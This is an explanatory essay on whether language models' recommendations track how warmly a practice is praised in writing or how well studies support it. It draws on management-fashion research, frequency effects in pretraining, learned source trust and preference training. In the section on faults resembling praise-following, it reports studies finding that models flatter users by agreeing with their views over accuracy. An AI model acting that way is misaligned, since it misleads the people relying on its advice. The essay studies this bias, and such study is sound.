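# Does Language Models' Advice Follow Praise in the Literature or Empirical Evidence?

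## What it means for advice to follow praise or evidence

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of writing. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, how to run a team, how to teach fractions and what to eat. Most such questions have several possible answers, and the option that writers recommend most warmly is not always the one that has done best in careful studies. A model's recommendations could therefore follow how often and how approvingly people write about an option, or the evidence that it works. Few researchers have tested directly which of these happens.

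Many people get advice from language models. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% use chatbots. One in five adults uses them for medical advice, and the same share uses them for information on diet and fitness. Among employed adults, 38% use them for tasks at work. More adults, 60%, read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so some people read a model's answers without using a chatbot. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion users and lists practical guidance among its leading uses.

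Figures for particular fields are less complete. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 22% of US adults use chatbots to learn about treatments. Among people who had recently used AI for health information, 59% asked about nutrition or exercise, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information*. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation surveyed 2,232 US public school teachers and found that 37% used AI at least monthly when preparing to teach. None of these surveys cleanly separates asking for advice from asking for facts. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) does, by counting only conversations in which people ask what they themselves should do. About 6% of conversations with Claude were of this kind, and over half of those concerned health or careers,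 though Claude's users are not representative of the public.

A widely used model that favors a fashionable method can mislead far more people than a consultant with the same bias, and people do act on models' advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had UK adults discuss their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, three-quarters reported having followed its advice. Trust in models is also fairly high. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults and found that 63% to 70% trusted models' information at least somewhat on subjects such as health and the law, though respondents trusted experts, search engines and friends more on most subjects.

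*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when the justification was bad. This is only slightly reassuring about advice that follows praise, because the literature already contains many justifications for a much-praised option.

### Praise, evidence and the pairs that separate them

*Prevalence* is how often a body of text discusses an option. *Approval* is how favourable that discussion is:

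approval = (favourable mentions − unfavourable mentions) ÷ all mentions

*Praise* means prevalence and approval together. Prevalence is how often an option is mentioned, and approval is how favourable those mentions are on a scale from −1 to 1. An option with 1,000 mentions, of which 700 are favourable, 100 unfavourable and 200 neutral, has an approval of 0.6. A notorious diet can have high prevalence and low approval, while an obscure method with a few devoted users can have low prevalence and high approval.

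*Evidence support* is how strongly good studies show that an option achieves a stated goal. The definition includes the goal because a practice that raises morale may not raise output. A *recommendation* is the option a model suggests, or ranks first, when someone with a goal asks what to do.

Suppose a warehouse manager wants fewer packing errors and is choosing between two invented practices. In the morning circle, the team talks for ten minutes before each shift. In the double count, a second worker recounts every order. The double count has moderate praise and moderate evidence, while the praise and evidence for the morning circle vary. One adviser looks only at praise, and another looks only at evidence.

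| Praise for the morning circle | Evidence for the morning circle | Praise-follower recommends | Evidence-follower recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | Morning circle | Morning circle |
| High | Weak | Morning circle | Double count |
| Low | Strong | Double count | Morning circle |
| Low | Weak | Double count | Double count |

The advisers disagree only when the circle has high praise and weak evidence, or low praise and strong evidence. In both cases the options form a *discordant pair*, meaning one has more praise and the other has better evidence. When the best-known option is also the best one, nobody can tell from a model's answers which adviser it resembles, however many questions it answers well. To find out, researchers must score its choices on discordant pairs.

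Following praise is generally a reasonable policy. Good results attract favourable writing, so praise carries some information about what works, and an adviser with no other information would do better by following it than by guessing. Following praise does harm only when praise and evidence favour different options.

"Weak evidence" can also mean either that nobody has run a good study of the morning circle or that several good studies have found it makes no difference to errors. Evidence support is low in both cases, but a manager might reasonably try the circle in the first and would have little reason to in the second.

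### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers build a chatbot's model in stages, starting with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. The corpus can include trial reports and systematic reviews alongside popular business books, blog posts and advertising. The model improves by predicting what writers wrote, whether or not their claims were correct or well tested.

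*Preference training* comes later and rewards answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate highly. In an example Anthropic describes, Claude writes two responses to an invented relationship problem, and a separate copy of Claude grades how well they follow the company's written principles for Claude's behaviour. The grade does not measure whether the advice would have worked for a real couple.

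The prompt and any retrieved documents also influence a model's advice. The *prompt* is the text a model receives, including the user's request and any instructions from the company running the service. A manager who writes "what do good warehouses do?" is asking for something different from one who writes "which of these has the best evidence for reducing errors?" In *retrieval*, a search system finds documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Those documents may be systematic reviews or a vendor's sales pages, so retrieval can shift a recommendation towards evidence or towards praise.

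### What counts as evidence that an option works

In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign people to an option or to a comparison group by chance, so that on average the groups differ only in what they receive. In the study of GPT-4o's advice, Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 2,302 people to nine conditions. The model gave advice on a personal matter in eight of them and chatted about hobbies in the ninth, the control group. Of those in the advice conditions, 75.6% later reported following the advice, against 59.5% of the control group. The estimated effect of the advice sessions is the difference of 16.1 percentage points, but without a control group, readers could mistake the full 75.6% for the effect.

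An *observational study* records what happens without assigning people to groups. In the same experiment, people were more likely to follow the advice when a conversation was denser in suggestions. This result is observational because the researchers did not control the density, and they warn against reading the link as cause and effect. People already keen to change something may have drawn more suggestions out of the model. Much writing in praise of management methods has the same weakness, since a successful firm that uses a method may owe its success to something else.

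An *effect size* is a measure of how much difference an option makes. In the trial just described, the difference is 16 percentage points, or a relative increase of 27%. The second figure sounds more impressive, but both describe the same result. When outcomes are measured on different scales, researchers often divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the double count cut a team's weekly errors by an average of 4, and the standard deviation across teams was 8, the standardised effect would be 0.5.

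A practice can also affect one outcome without affecting another. Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed the model's advice, but two to three weeks later their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies. How readily people adopt something is a poor guide to whether it helps them, and this also applies to a management method that thousands of firms have adopted.

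A single trial can mislead by chance or through flaws in its design. In a *systematic review*, researchers use a stated method to find and weigh all the research on a question, which makes it harder to pick out only the favorable studies. They often also grade their *certainty* in the result, commonly on a four-step scale from high to very low. Certainty is separate from effect size, so a huge benefit reported by a few poor studies can deserve much less confidence than a small benefit found in many good trials. An adviser who follows evidence has to weigh both, and sometimes has to say that nobody knows which option is better.

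### Other faults that resemble following praise

A model can follow praise without saying anything false. It may describe the morning circle accurately, mention that many companies like it, and recommend it. This fault is different from inventing facts, as a model does when it cites a trial of the circle that never took place. The two can occur together, as when a model makes up a study to support a fashionable choice, but correcting the citation would not change the recommendation.

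*Sycophancy* is agreeing with what the user says or assumes at the expense of accuracy, so the answer changes with the user's views. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations, and in 18% of those where people had pushed back against Claude. *Tailored to you* also cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which several models' advice was more sycophantic than advice crowdsourced from people. A sycophantic model would endorse the double count for a manager who already liked it, whereas a model that follows praise would recommend the circle even to a manager who had expressed no opinion. A fair test therefore has to keep the user's own view out of the question.

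Following outdated evidence is a different error from following praise. If a new review overturns the case for the double count after a model's training ends, the model may keep recommending the double count because the evidence it was trained on supported it. Training on newer documents should fix this error, but it may not fix a tendency to follow praise, because newer documents contain praise too.

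Giving everyone the same answer, another complaint about models, doesn't make the advice wrong. If the double count worked best in every warehouse, a model would be right to recommend it to all of them. Following praise probably does encourage uniform advice, though, because an option's reputation is the same for every warehouse while the facts differ.

A model's recommendations can also differ from what it states as true. A model might correctly say that good studies do not support the morning circle, then put the circle at the top of its list when a manager asks how to reduce errors. A test of factual knowledge would miss this difference. The difference can be justified. NYU's *AI advice in the real world*, from a research group that studies advice on security and personal safety, argues that good advice must not only be correct but also come from the right sources, fit the user's situation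 and lead to safe, feasible steps. A warehouse with one worker on each shift cannot use the double count, however good the trials. A departure from the evidence therefore counts against a model only if cost and circumstances do not explain it.

### The argument for expecting models to follow praise

The suspicion that models follow praise rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

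1. Praise and evidence support often part, so that discordant pairs are common in the fields where people want advice.
2. Training makes a model's recommendations depend on how often and how approvingly its training text discusses each option.
3. Later training does not undo this dependence.
4. Models therefore choose the praised option where praise and evidence part.

The first premise is about human writing, and it could be true in management but false in dentistry, for example. In a field where it is false, a model whose advice follows praise does little harm.

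The second claim is easy to overstate. The text that models learn from also includes trial reports and systematic reviews, so the argument works only if praise outweighs what a model has learned about the evidence. If praise had a weaker influence, it would change the advice only when the evidence for the options was nearly balanced.

On the third premise, preference training could push either way. Raters may reward answers that admit uncertainty, or they may prefer confident, familiar-sounding ones. Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion describes a tendency, which a good prompt or a well-chosen document might reverse in a given conversation.

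Even when a model recommends the option that the literature praises, the praise may not be the reason. The model may pick that option because it is cheaper, or because the question hinted at it. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina report that models favour fashionable business ideas, a pattern they call "trendslop", but this finding describes only what models choose. To show that praise in the training text caused the choice, someone would have to change the praise while holding the evidence fixed, and see whether the recommendation changed.

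## How management ideas become fashionable without proof

The argument's first premise is that praise and evidence often favour different options. Management is a good field for examining this because researchers there have spent more than three decades studying how techniques rise and fall in popularity, and a few have checked whether the popular ones worked.

Much of this research builds on a theory by Eric Abrahamson of Columbia University. His paper *Management Fashion* (1996) defines a management fashion as a fairly short-lived collective belief, spread by "fashion setters", that a technique is at the forefront of rational management progress. A technique can be fashionable under this definition whether or not it works. The definition excludes some rises and falls in a technique's use, such as those that occur only because a regulator requires the technique and later drops the requirement.

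### Who sets fashions and why managers follow them

The fashion setters are consulting firms, management gurus, business publications and business schools. Abrahamson describes them as racing to sense what managers will want next and offer it first. Someone, often a practising manager, first invents a technique or revives a forgotten one. Fashion setters then select the techniques they expect managers to want, write the case for them, and spread it through books, magazines, journals and textbooks.

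Promoters of a management technique can use evidence when they argue for it, but they don't have to. They must persuade managers that some goal is urgent and that the technique is the most efficient way to reach it. A solid body of research supported job enrichment, which gives workers more varied and responsible tasks. Other arguments rest on the example of a few successful companies. Promoters of quality circles, in which workers meet to discuss how to improve their product, argued roughly that Japanese firms had used them during Japan's economic miracle, so American firms should use them too. Writers sometimes cited business school research, not always accurately, to make such arguments look scientific.

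Managers want these techniques partly because of what other people expect of them. Under what Abrahamson calls the norm of rationality, a firm's stakeholders expect its managers to use the most efficient means to important ends. Often nobody knows which means are most efficient, so managers use methods that others believe are efficient. Under the norm of progress, people also expect managers to keep adopting new and better methods. A technique therefore has to look both rational and new, or the manager who uses it will seem reckless or behind the times.

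The norm of progress limits how long a method attracts praise. Using a method that every firm has used for 20 years no longer makes a manager look progressive, even if it reduces errors as well as it ever did. Fashion could therefore produce discordant pairs both by attracting praise to untested techniques and by drawing it away from proven ones.

Psychology also helps make management ideas fashionable. Abrahamson suggests that managers like to stand out without seeming eccentric, that disappointed managers are more willing to believe in a quick cure, and that well-regarded firms drop an idea once lesser firms have copied it. But managers also face real problems, such as new competitors, recessions and labour disputes, and some of these never go away. Centralising a firm increases control but stifles its divisions, and decentralising does the reverse, so each policy eventually creates demand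 for the other. Writers could therefore praise centralisation in one decade and decentralisation in the next without any new evidence about either.

Abrahamson offered these ideas as propositions for others to test, but some readers took the theory to mean that managers are simply gullible. Abrahamson (1996) replied in *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths* that fashions deserve serious study because psychological and social forces are not the only forces that drive them.

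### Measuring a fashion by counting articles

Researchers usually measure a management fashion by counting the articles that mention the technique each year in a database of business periodicals. In Abrahamson's count, articles on quality circles multiplied in the early 1980s, began to decline after 1983 and were back at their earlier level by 1986. The proceedings of the quality circle association's annual meetings grew longer and then shorter in much the same way.

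Companies followed a similar path. Abrahamson cites a survey in which nearly a third of US organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting quality circles between 1980 and 1982. By another estimate, 90% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, adopted them. According to a later survey, more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted quality circles in the 1980s had abandoned them by 1987.

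Article counts are easy to collect, even for periods many decades ago. The number of articles on employee share ownership rose and fell in three waves between 1914 and 1986, so such waves are not unique to recent decades. But counts measure only how much is written about an idea, so researchers have to measure approval separately.

In *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999) examined both how much people wrote about quality circles and how they wrote about them. The writing was emotional, enthusiastic and poorly reasoned as the fashion grew, then became calmer, better reasoned and more qualified as it declined. They call this pattern "superstitious" collective learning, in which people feel they are learning what works but misjudge which actions lead to which results. They studied only one fashion, and others may have followed a different course.

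If the pattern is common, it affects any large collection of text, because praise piles up before evaluation. Nobody can study a technique's results until some firms have used it, whereas promoters can start writing at once. Suppose that writers on the morning circle, the invented ten-minute team talk, produced these articles:

| Period | Articles | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neutral | Approval |
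|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upswing | 1,000 | 800 | 50 | 150 | 0.75 |
| Downswing | 400 | 100 | 180 | 120 | −0.20 |
| Both together | 1,400 | 900 | 230 | 270 | 0.48 |

A manager who read only the later, better-informed articles would be wary of the circle, while one who pooled all 1,400 would find it well liked. Even if the downswing had produced 1,000 articles in the same proportions, overall approval would still be about 0.28. A collection that ended at the peak would contain little but praise. Researchers could make similar counts in language models' training text.

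The real balance may be less lopsided. The number of articles on quality circles fell over several years, so many were also written during the decline, and a qualified article is not necessarily unfavourable. Readers who know the dates can also give later articles more weight.

### Whether academic journals act as a check

Magazines may promote management techniques before scholars test them, which limits how far academic journals can correct this imbalance. *Where do management fashions come from, and how long do they stay?* (Spell, 1999) compared publications on five fashions: benchmarking, pay for performance, quality circles, peer review and management by objectives. The results supported the hypothesis that fashions appear in the popular press before the academic literature. Some also appeared in a specialist area before spreading to general management publications.

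According to Abrahamson, an earlier study by Barley, Meyer and Gash similarly suggested that the popular press shaped academic writing on corporate culture, rather than the reverse. In *The diffusion of management fads*, Pollach (2022) found that most fads rose and fell in similar ways in academic and practitioner journals, and describes the two communities as taking up and abandoning fads together. This is compatible with Spell's result, since academics could join a fashion slightly late and still follow its rise and fall.

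Academics have an incentive to study fashionable techniques. In 1994 Dean and Bowen, in a passage Abrahamson quotes, warned that management theorists risked their credibility by ignoring total quality, which was then important in practice. That is a sensible reason to study a technique, but it means the number of academic papers about it partly reflects its popularity with managers. Treating those papers as independent support therefore counts some of that popularity twice.

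Most of these studies relied on printed periodicals. *Fads and Fashions in Management Practices* (2020), Abrahamson and Piazza's review of three decades of research, argues that social media and constant internet access have radically changed how managers find new practices and how those practices spread. Its examples run from Six Sigma, a quality programme, to agile management, and artificial intelligence would now clearly belong among them. A count of journal and magazine articles can therefore miss much of the praise for a recent technique, while text gathered from the web may include it.

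### What firms gained from following fashions

The lack of early testing would matter less if popular techniques usually turned out well. In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) examined what firms gained from three popular ideas of the early 1990s: quality programmes, work teams and employee empowerment. They studied the 100 largest US industrial corporations for which they had data on reputation or executive pay.

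Staw and Epstein measured each firm's link with these ideas in three ways. *Exposure* was the number of press articles mentioning both the firm and one of the ideas, adjusted for the firm's size. *Focus* was the share of all the firm's press coverage that mentioned the ideas, about 2% on average. Both measure how often the press mentioned the ideas, not whether it approved of them. The third measure was whether the firm had seriously tried to implement total quality management (TQM), a company-wide programme for improving quality. This came from Easton and Jarrell, who had earlier interviewed managers and identified 36 of the 100 firms as TQM users.

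None of the three measures predicted better financial performance, which Staw and Epstein scored by combining returns on sales, assets and equity. Firms with more focus in 1994 did slightly worse in 1995. Each extra percentage point of coverage went with a score 0.16 lower, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.94. After accounting for earlier performance, Staw and Epstein found no significant effect in either direction over three to five years. TQM users improved by 0.16 more than other firms, but the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 0.18. The sample was too small to rule out a worthwhile gain.

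Firms that used TQM did gain in reputation. After adjusting for size, profitability and earlier reputation, Staw and Epstein found that they scored 0.35 higher in 1995 in *Fortune* magazine's survey of executives, directors and financial analysts. The average score across firms was 6.67, with a standard deviation of 0.88. Firms linked to TQM in the press also had better reputations, even after accounting for whether they used it. Respondents rated the linked firms as more innovative and better managed, but not as financially sounder. Financial analysts, whose job is to predict earnings, were swayed about as much as executives in the same industry.

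Chief executives also received higher salaries and bonuses when the press linked their firms with the popular ideas, although the firms' financial performance had no significant effect on this pay. Their long-term compensation, which companies generally tie to performance goals, was not higher. An executive could therefore gain from a technique that did nothing for the firm, and would have a reason to adopt the next popular one.

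Despite these results, quality programmes, teams and empowerment may still have been useful. Staw and Epstein point out that a technique might reduce defects or staff turnover in one plant without visibly changing the profits of a huge corporation. Widespread adoption can also hide a benefit, because firms that all improve together will not differ much in performance. Staw and Epstein conclude that press coverage linking firms with popular techniques was basically unrelated to the firms' financial performance. They also criticise fellow researchers for promoting formulas for success as confidently as the business press does, and suggest that researchers publicly express doubt about unproven techniques instead.

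Fashions in technology had a better record. In *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, Wang (2010) studied 109 Fortune 500 companies between 1994 and 2003 and eight innovations, including e-commerce, data warehouses and customer relationship management software. Wang used press articles to measure each company's association with the innovations and an annual survey to measure its planned spending on them.

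The social rewards resembled those in the earlier study. When the number of articles linking a company with an increasingly popular technology rose by 1%, its reputation score was 0.52% higher the next year, even if it had not invested in the technology. The chief executive's pay was about 0.27% higher. Each $1 million invested was associated with about $45,000 more in the chief executive's pay, regardless of the company's performance. Wang also reports a gain in reputation of 0.66 points on a ten-point scale for each $1 million, a rate that can't continue for large budgets. Technologies past their peak in the press brought no gain in reputation, as the norm of progress would predict.

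Press mentions alone were not linked to later financial performance, but investment was. Companies that invested more than their peers performed worse the following year and better by the third. Wang attributes this pattern to new systems disrupting work before they improve it. Most of the eight innovations became part of companies' ordinary operations. The study is observational, so better-run companies may simply have invested more. Still, an evaluation after one year would have missed the improvement seen by the third.

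For the first premise, the two studies support only the modest claim that a large firm's public link with a fashion is a poor guide to its financial results. Neither study compares a fashionable technique with a rival, so neither can identify a discordant pair. Researchers also tend to study famous fashions, so their cases can't show how often praise diverges from evidence across management as a whole.

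### When popularity is itself evidence

A manager who can't test a technique might infer that it works because thousands of firms use it. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* (Rosenkopf and Abrahamson, 1999) includes this reasoning among the theories of why innovations spread, with non-adopters assuming that adopters know something they don't. That assumption is often correct. Real problems drive some of the demand for new techniques, and *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (Abrahamson, 1991) argues that the processes that spread efficient innovations may operate alongside those that spread inefficient ones.

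This inference is stronger when more of the adopters judged the practice for themselves. Suppose a manager who examines a practice independently adopts it 60% of the time if it works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Each independent adoption then multiplies the odds that the practice works by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Five such adoptions raise even odds to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. If one manager examined the practice and the other four copied, an observer still sees five adopters, but the odds are only 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

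Copying seems to become more common as an innovation spreads. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson cite research on firms that reorganised into separate divisions, a structure meant to help companies that had diversified into several businesses. Diversified firms were more likely than others to adopt it from the 1940s to the 1960s, but not afterwards, which suggests that later adopters had other reasons. Researchers have found similar patterns for other innovations, so early adoptions may be better evidence than late ones that an innovation is useful.

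Rosenkopf and Abrahamson distinguish two influences on a firm that is deciding whether to adopt. Informational influence comes from the results that earlier adopters achieved. Reputational influence comes from how many firms have adopted and how highly others regard them. In their computer model, a firm adopts when this sum is above zero:

own profit estimate + A × (total reputation of adopters) + (1 − A) × (adopters' average profit)

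A stands for ambiguity, meaning how hard it is to tell whether an innovation pays, on a scale from 0 to 1. As A rises, firms give more weight to reputation and less to results. Firms learn the results only after a delay.

Take a firm that expects to lose 1 unit by adopting, and suppose that earlier adopters did lose 1 unit each on average. If every adopter has a reputation of 1, the formula gives the number of adopters needed to win the firm over:

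| Ambiguity (A) | Before results are known | After results are known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 |

Rosenkopf and Abrahamson simulated groups of 20 firms, so at the lowest ambiguity this firm would never adopt. At the highest, three adopters are enough even though all the firms can see the losses. In between, much depends on how quickly firms learn of the losses, because a bandwagon that reaches six adopters before then can keep growing. In the simulations, the length of this delay likewise mattered at moderate ambiguity but made little difference when ambiguity was very low or high. The model assumes that firms never drop an innovation, and its innovations were unprofitable on average by design. It therefore shows how a losing technique can spread among firms that know about the losses, but not how often this happens.

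A technique's popularity is weak evidence that it works when its results are hard to judge and firms copy those they admire. Many management techniques meet these conditions, since even researchers with five years of company accounts struggled to find the effect of TQM on profits. Published praise has the same weakness, because fifty articles that repeat one company's success story should count as one observation, not fifty.

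## How repeated and approving text becomes a model's recommendation

When fifty articles retell one company's success, a language model is trained to predict the words of all fifty. Developers usually remove exact copies from the training text, but retellings in different words remain. Anyone who expects models to follow praise for this reason assumes that such training makes their recommendations depend on praise, and that later training doesn't remove this dependence.

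### From passages to probabilities

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages that answer the same question. In 900 of them the writer recommends option A, and in 100 the writer recommends option B. During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, including at the point where the writer names the option. Its error there, called the *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the writer used. If it gives A the probability p and B the rest, its average loss over the 1,000 passages is:

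average loss = −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.33 at p = 0.9. At p = 0.99 the loss rises to 0.47, because the model gives B a probability of only 1% and each of the 100 passages that recommend B therefore adds much more to the loss. The minimum is at exactly p = 0.9, so the best-fitting prediction is 90% A, the same proportion as in the text, whether or not A works.

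The model's advice also depends on how the system turns these probabilities into an answer:

| How the system chooses | Answers that recommend A |
|---|---|
| Draws at random from the predicted probabilities | 90% |
| Squares the probabilities, rescales them, then draws | 98.8% |
| Always takes the likeliest answer | 100% |

Suppose 90% of writers recommend A and 10% recommend B, and a model initially recommends each at the same rate. Later training can make likely answers even more likely. A simple approximation of this effect is to square both probabilities, giving 0.81 and 0.01, then divide each by their sum, giving 98.8% and 1.2%. The model could therefore recommend A almost every time without any new evidence for it.

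The same model may also have learned the research findings. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 passages cite systematic reviews, and that 40 of those favour B. If a prompt evokes these passages, perhaps by asking what reviews have found, the model recommends B 80% of the time. A plain request for advice evokes the whole collection, so the model recommends A 90% of the time, even if it has learned the review findings. With the review prompt, sharpening favours B, since squaring raises its share from 80% to 94%.

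The example counts recommendations, so it combines prevalence with approval. A passage that mentions A only to warn against it shouldn't make a model more likely to recommend A, although it may make the model more likely to mention A. Researchers working with real training text have mostly counted mentions, which measure only prevalence.

### What counts of real training text show

Most companies keep their training text private, but the developers of the OLMo models publish all of theirs. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train two OLMo models. They then gave the models pairs of these names and asked which was more popular. The resulting rankings had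 a correlation with the counts of 0.795 for the larger model and 0.737 for the smaller one, where 1 would mean the same order.

The selection of names inflates these correlations. For each type of name, Mozafari and colleagues kept only the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest from a larger sample, so a model that could only tell famous names from obscure ones would score well. The larger model's correlation was 0.509 within the most-mentioned group and 0.308 within the least-mentioned group. The question is also about popularity, so fame is a proper basis for the answer, and a model could correctly identify A as better known and still recommend B.

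Questions with a right answer are more informative, because the option mentioned more often can be the wrong one. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about three times as often in the training text of OLMo-2, an earlier OLMo generation, but Brazil is about 15 times the size. Such a question resembles a discordant pair, with frequency of mention in place of praise and a known fact in place of evidence.

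Chan and colleagues trained small models from scratch and tested them many times during training. At first the models chose whichever name had appeared more often in their training text. Later they chose the first or the last name in the question. They began choosing the correct answer only after that, and only in some conditions. To find the cause, the researchers changed the training text so that it mentioned countries about equally often. The early preference for frequent names nearly disappeared, and the models learned to answer correctly sooner. Selecting passages to even out the counts also changed the text's subject matter, which may account for some of the difference.

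Models never learned the task when correct comparisons made up 0.01% of the training text, but they did when the share was 0.1%. Even then, they were more accurate on questions where the right answer was also the more frequent name. Frequency can serve as a shortcut because it often points to the right answer. Countries that writers mention more often tend to be larger, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales.

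Four full OLMo-2 models, trained without any added comparisons, went through the same early stages. The two smaller models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, never learned to compare countries by area. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to after about 1 trillion tokens of training, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. At the earliest saved checkpoint of the largest model, frequency best explained its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task.

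Larger models with enough relevant text largely stopped relying on the shortcut, which is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants advice based on evidence. But the area of Brazil is an undisputed fact that many documents state in the same way, whereas good studies of a management technique may be few, and writers may disagree about what they show. If learning to use evidence also requires a minimum density of relevant text, a model could learn to do so for geography but not for quality circles. The experiments don't test this, and Chan and colleagues changed the training text only for their small models.

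### Brands, corpus frequency and even-handed lists

*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) examines brand recommendations, which are closer to ordinary advice. Żatuchin asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro 250 questions about business software, consulting, financial technology, online shopping and health technology, asking each question five times in February 2026 and again in September. For each industry, Żatuchin recorded how often the answers named each of ten brands.

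Żatuchin expects frequency in the training text and preference training to have opposite effects on recommendations. If frequency were the only influence, recommendations should be more concentrated among the leading brands than brand size is, which Żatuchin calls amplification. Preference training may reward complete, even-handed answers that list several plausible choices. If it acted alone, recommendations should be spread more evenly across brands than size is, which Żatuchin calls compression.

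In all five industries, brands differed less in how often they were recommended than in size. Żatuchin measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all ten brands have equal shares and 0.9 when one brand has the whole total. In business software, the coefficient was 0.19 for recommendations and 0.81 for annual revenue or the nearest comparable figure. Salesforce had 85% of the sampled software brands' revenue, but HubSpot, with less than a tenth of Salesforce's revenue, appeared in more answers (about 40%, compared with 34%). Larger brands still tended to appear more often, with a rank correlation of 0.635 across the 47 brands with size figures.

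Compression is only one explanation for these results. An answer can name five brands, whereas each dollar a customer spends goes to one, so mentions will tend to be spread more evenly than revenue, however the model was trained. Averaging across questions also hides brands that dominate the answers to particular ones. For 204 of the 250 questions in February, at least one sampled brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers. A model may consistently recommend one brand for small online shops and another for large banks, so that its recommendations look evenly spread only when the questions are combined.

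Żatuchin did not measure how often the brands appeared in training text or what effect preference training had, and so does not claim a cause. The two systems that answered without searching the web named the same leading brand on 74% of questions in February, while each agreed with Perplexity, which does search, on about 64%. This is consistent with separately built models learning similar brand reputations from similar text, although the systems also differ in other ways. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which develops tools for tracking brands in AI answers.

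An earlier version of the study miscounted mentions by matching "ey" inside words such as "they" and "key", which put the consulting firm EY in nearly 96% of answers about consulting. The corrected figure is 59%. Even with accurate counts, revenue is a poor measure of whether a product works, so these results concern how models treat prominence, not whether they follow evidence.

### Learned trust in sources

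A simple count of statements gives an advertisement the same weight as a systematic review, but training can lead a model to distinguish between sources by their reliability. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using random strings to label two sources. They further trained an existing model on statements linking made-up names to famous people, such as one identifying "xyz" as Cleopatra. Statements from one source agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data, while statements from the other contradicted them.

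The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, without questions and answers to show which were right. In tests, the model relied more on the new statements from the source that had proved reliable. The difference was small but grew with model size. However, in a test that asked directly whom the made-up names referred to, statements with a completely new label did better than those from the reliable source, and the researchers could not explain why.

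*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with two news outlets that gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots. Other descriptions in the training data, which named no source, matched one outlet more often, and the models learned to give that outlet's answers.

Both findings suggest that models do more than tally passages. But in both experiments, a reliable source is one that agrees with other text in the training data, because a model trained only on text can judge reliability only by agreement. In the example of 1,000 passages, most of the text favours A, while most passages that cite systematic reviews favour B, so the reviews would look unreliable on that question. A model might still give them weight if it had learned to trust reviews on other subjects, where they agree with ordinary writing. Learned trust could therefore help or hurt the better-supported option, and neither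 experiment used a discordant pair that would show which.

Models also respond to sources named in a prompt, and this begins in pretraining. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) inserted claims about the answer before multiple-choice questions. Even *base models*, which have only been pretrained, moved further towards an answer when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was nearly always wrong. But a sentence that named one of the options without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

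Repetition can also override a model's preference for credible sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of documents that disagreed about fictional people, places and products. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over individuals. They also favoured higher-circulation newspapers and social media accounts with more followers, so popularity served as a sign of credibility.

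Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred the government's claim to a social media user's until the user's document was included twice. All 13 models then preferred the user's claim, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points, although the second copy added no information. When a single copy appeared under the names of two different users, the shift was only about 6 points and the models still preferred the government's claim.

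These conflicts were between documents in the prompt, so they don't show what repetition does during pretraining, but they are directly relevant to retrieval. A search for advice on a popular technique could return four retellings of one success story and one systematic review. A model with this weakness might follow the retellings, even if it would follow the review over any one of them.

### Familiar wording in preference training

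*Post-training* is everything developers do after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and continues with preference training. The people who rate answers at that stage can add their own bias.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined whether raters prefer typical text. The study used 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection in which people had scored answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The researchers measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a base model gave to its words. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful.

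Their analysis treats the reward an answer receives as a sum:

reward = quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

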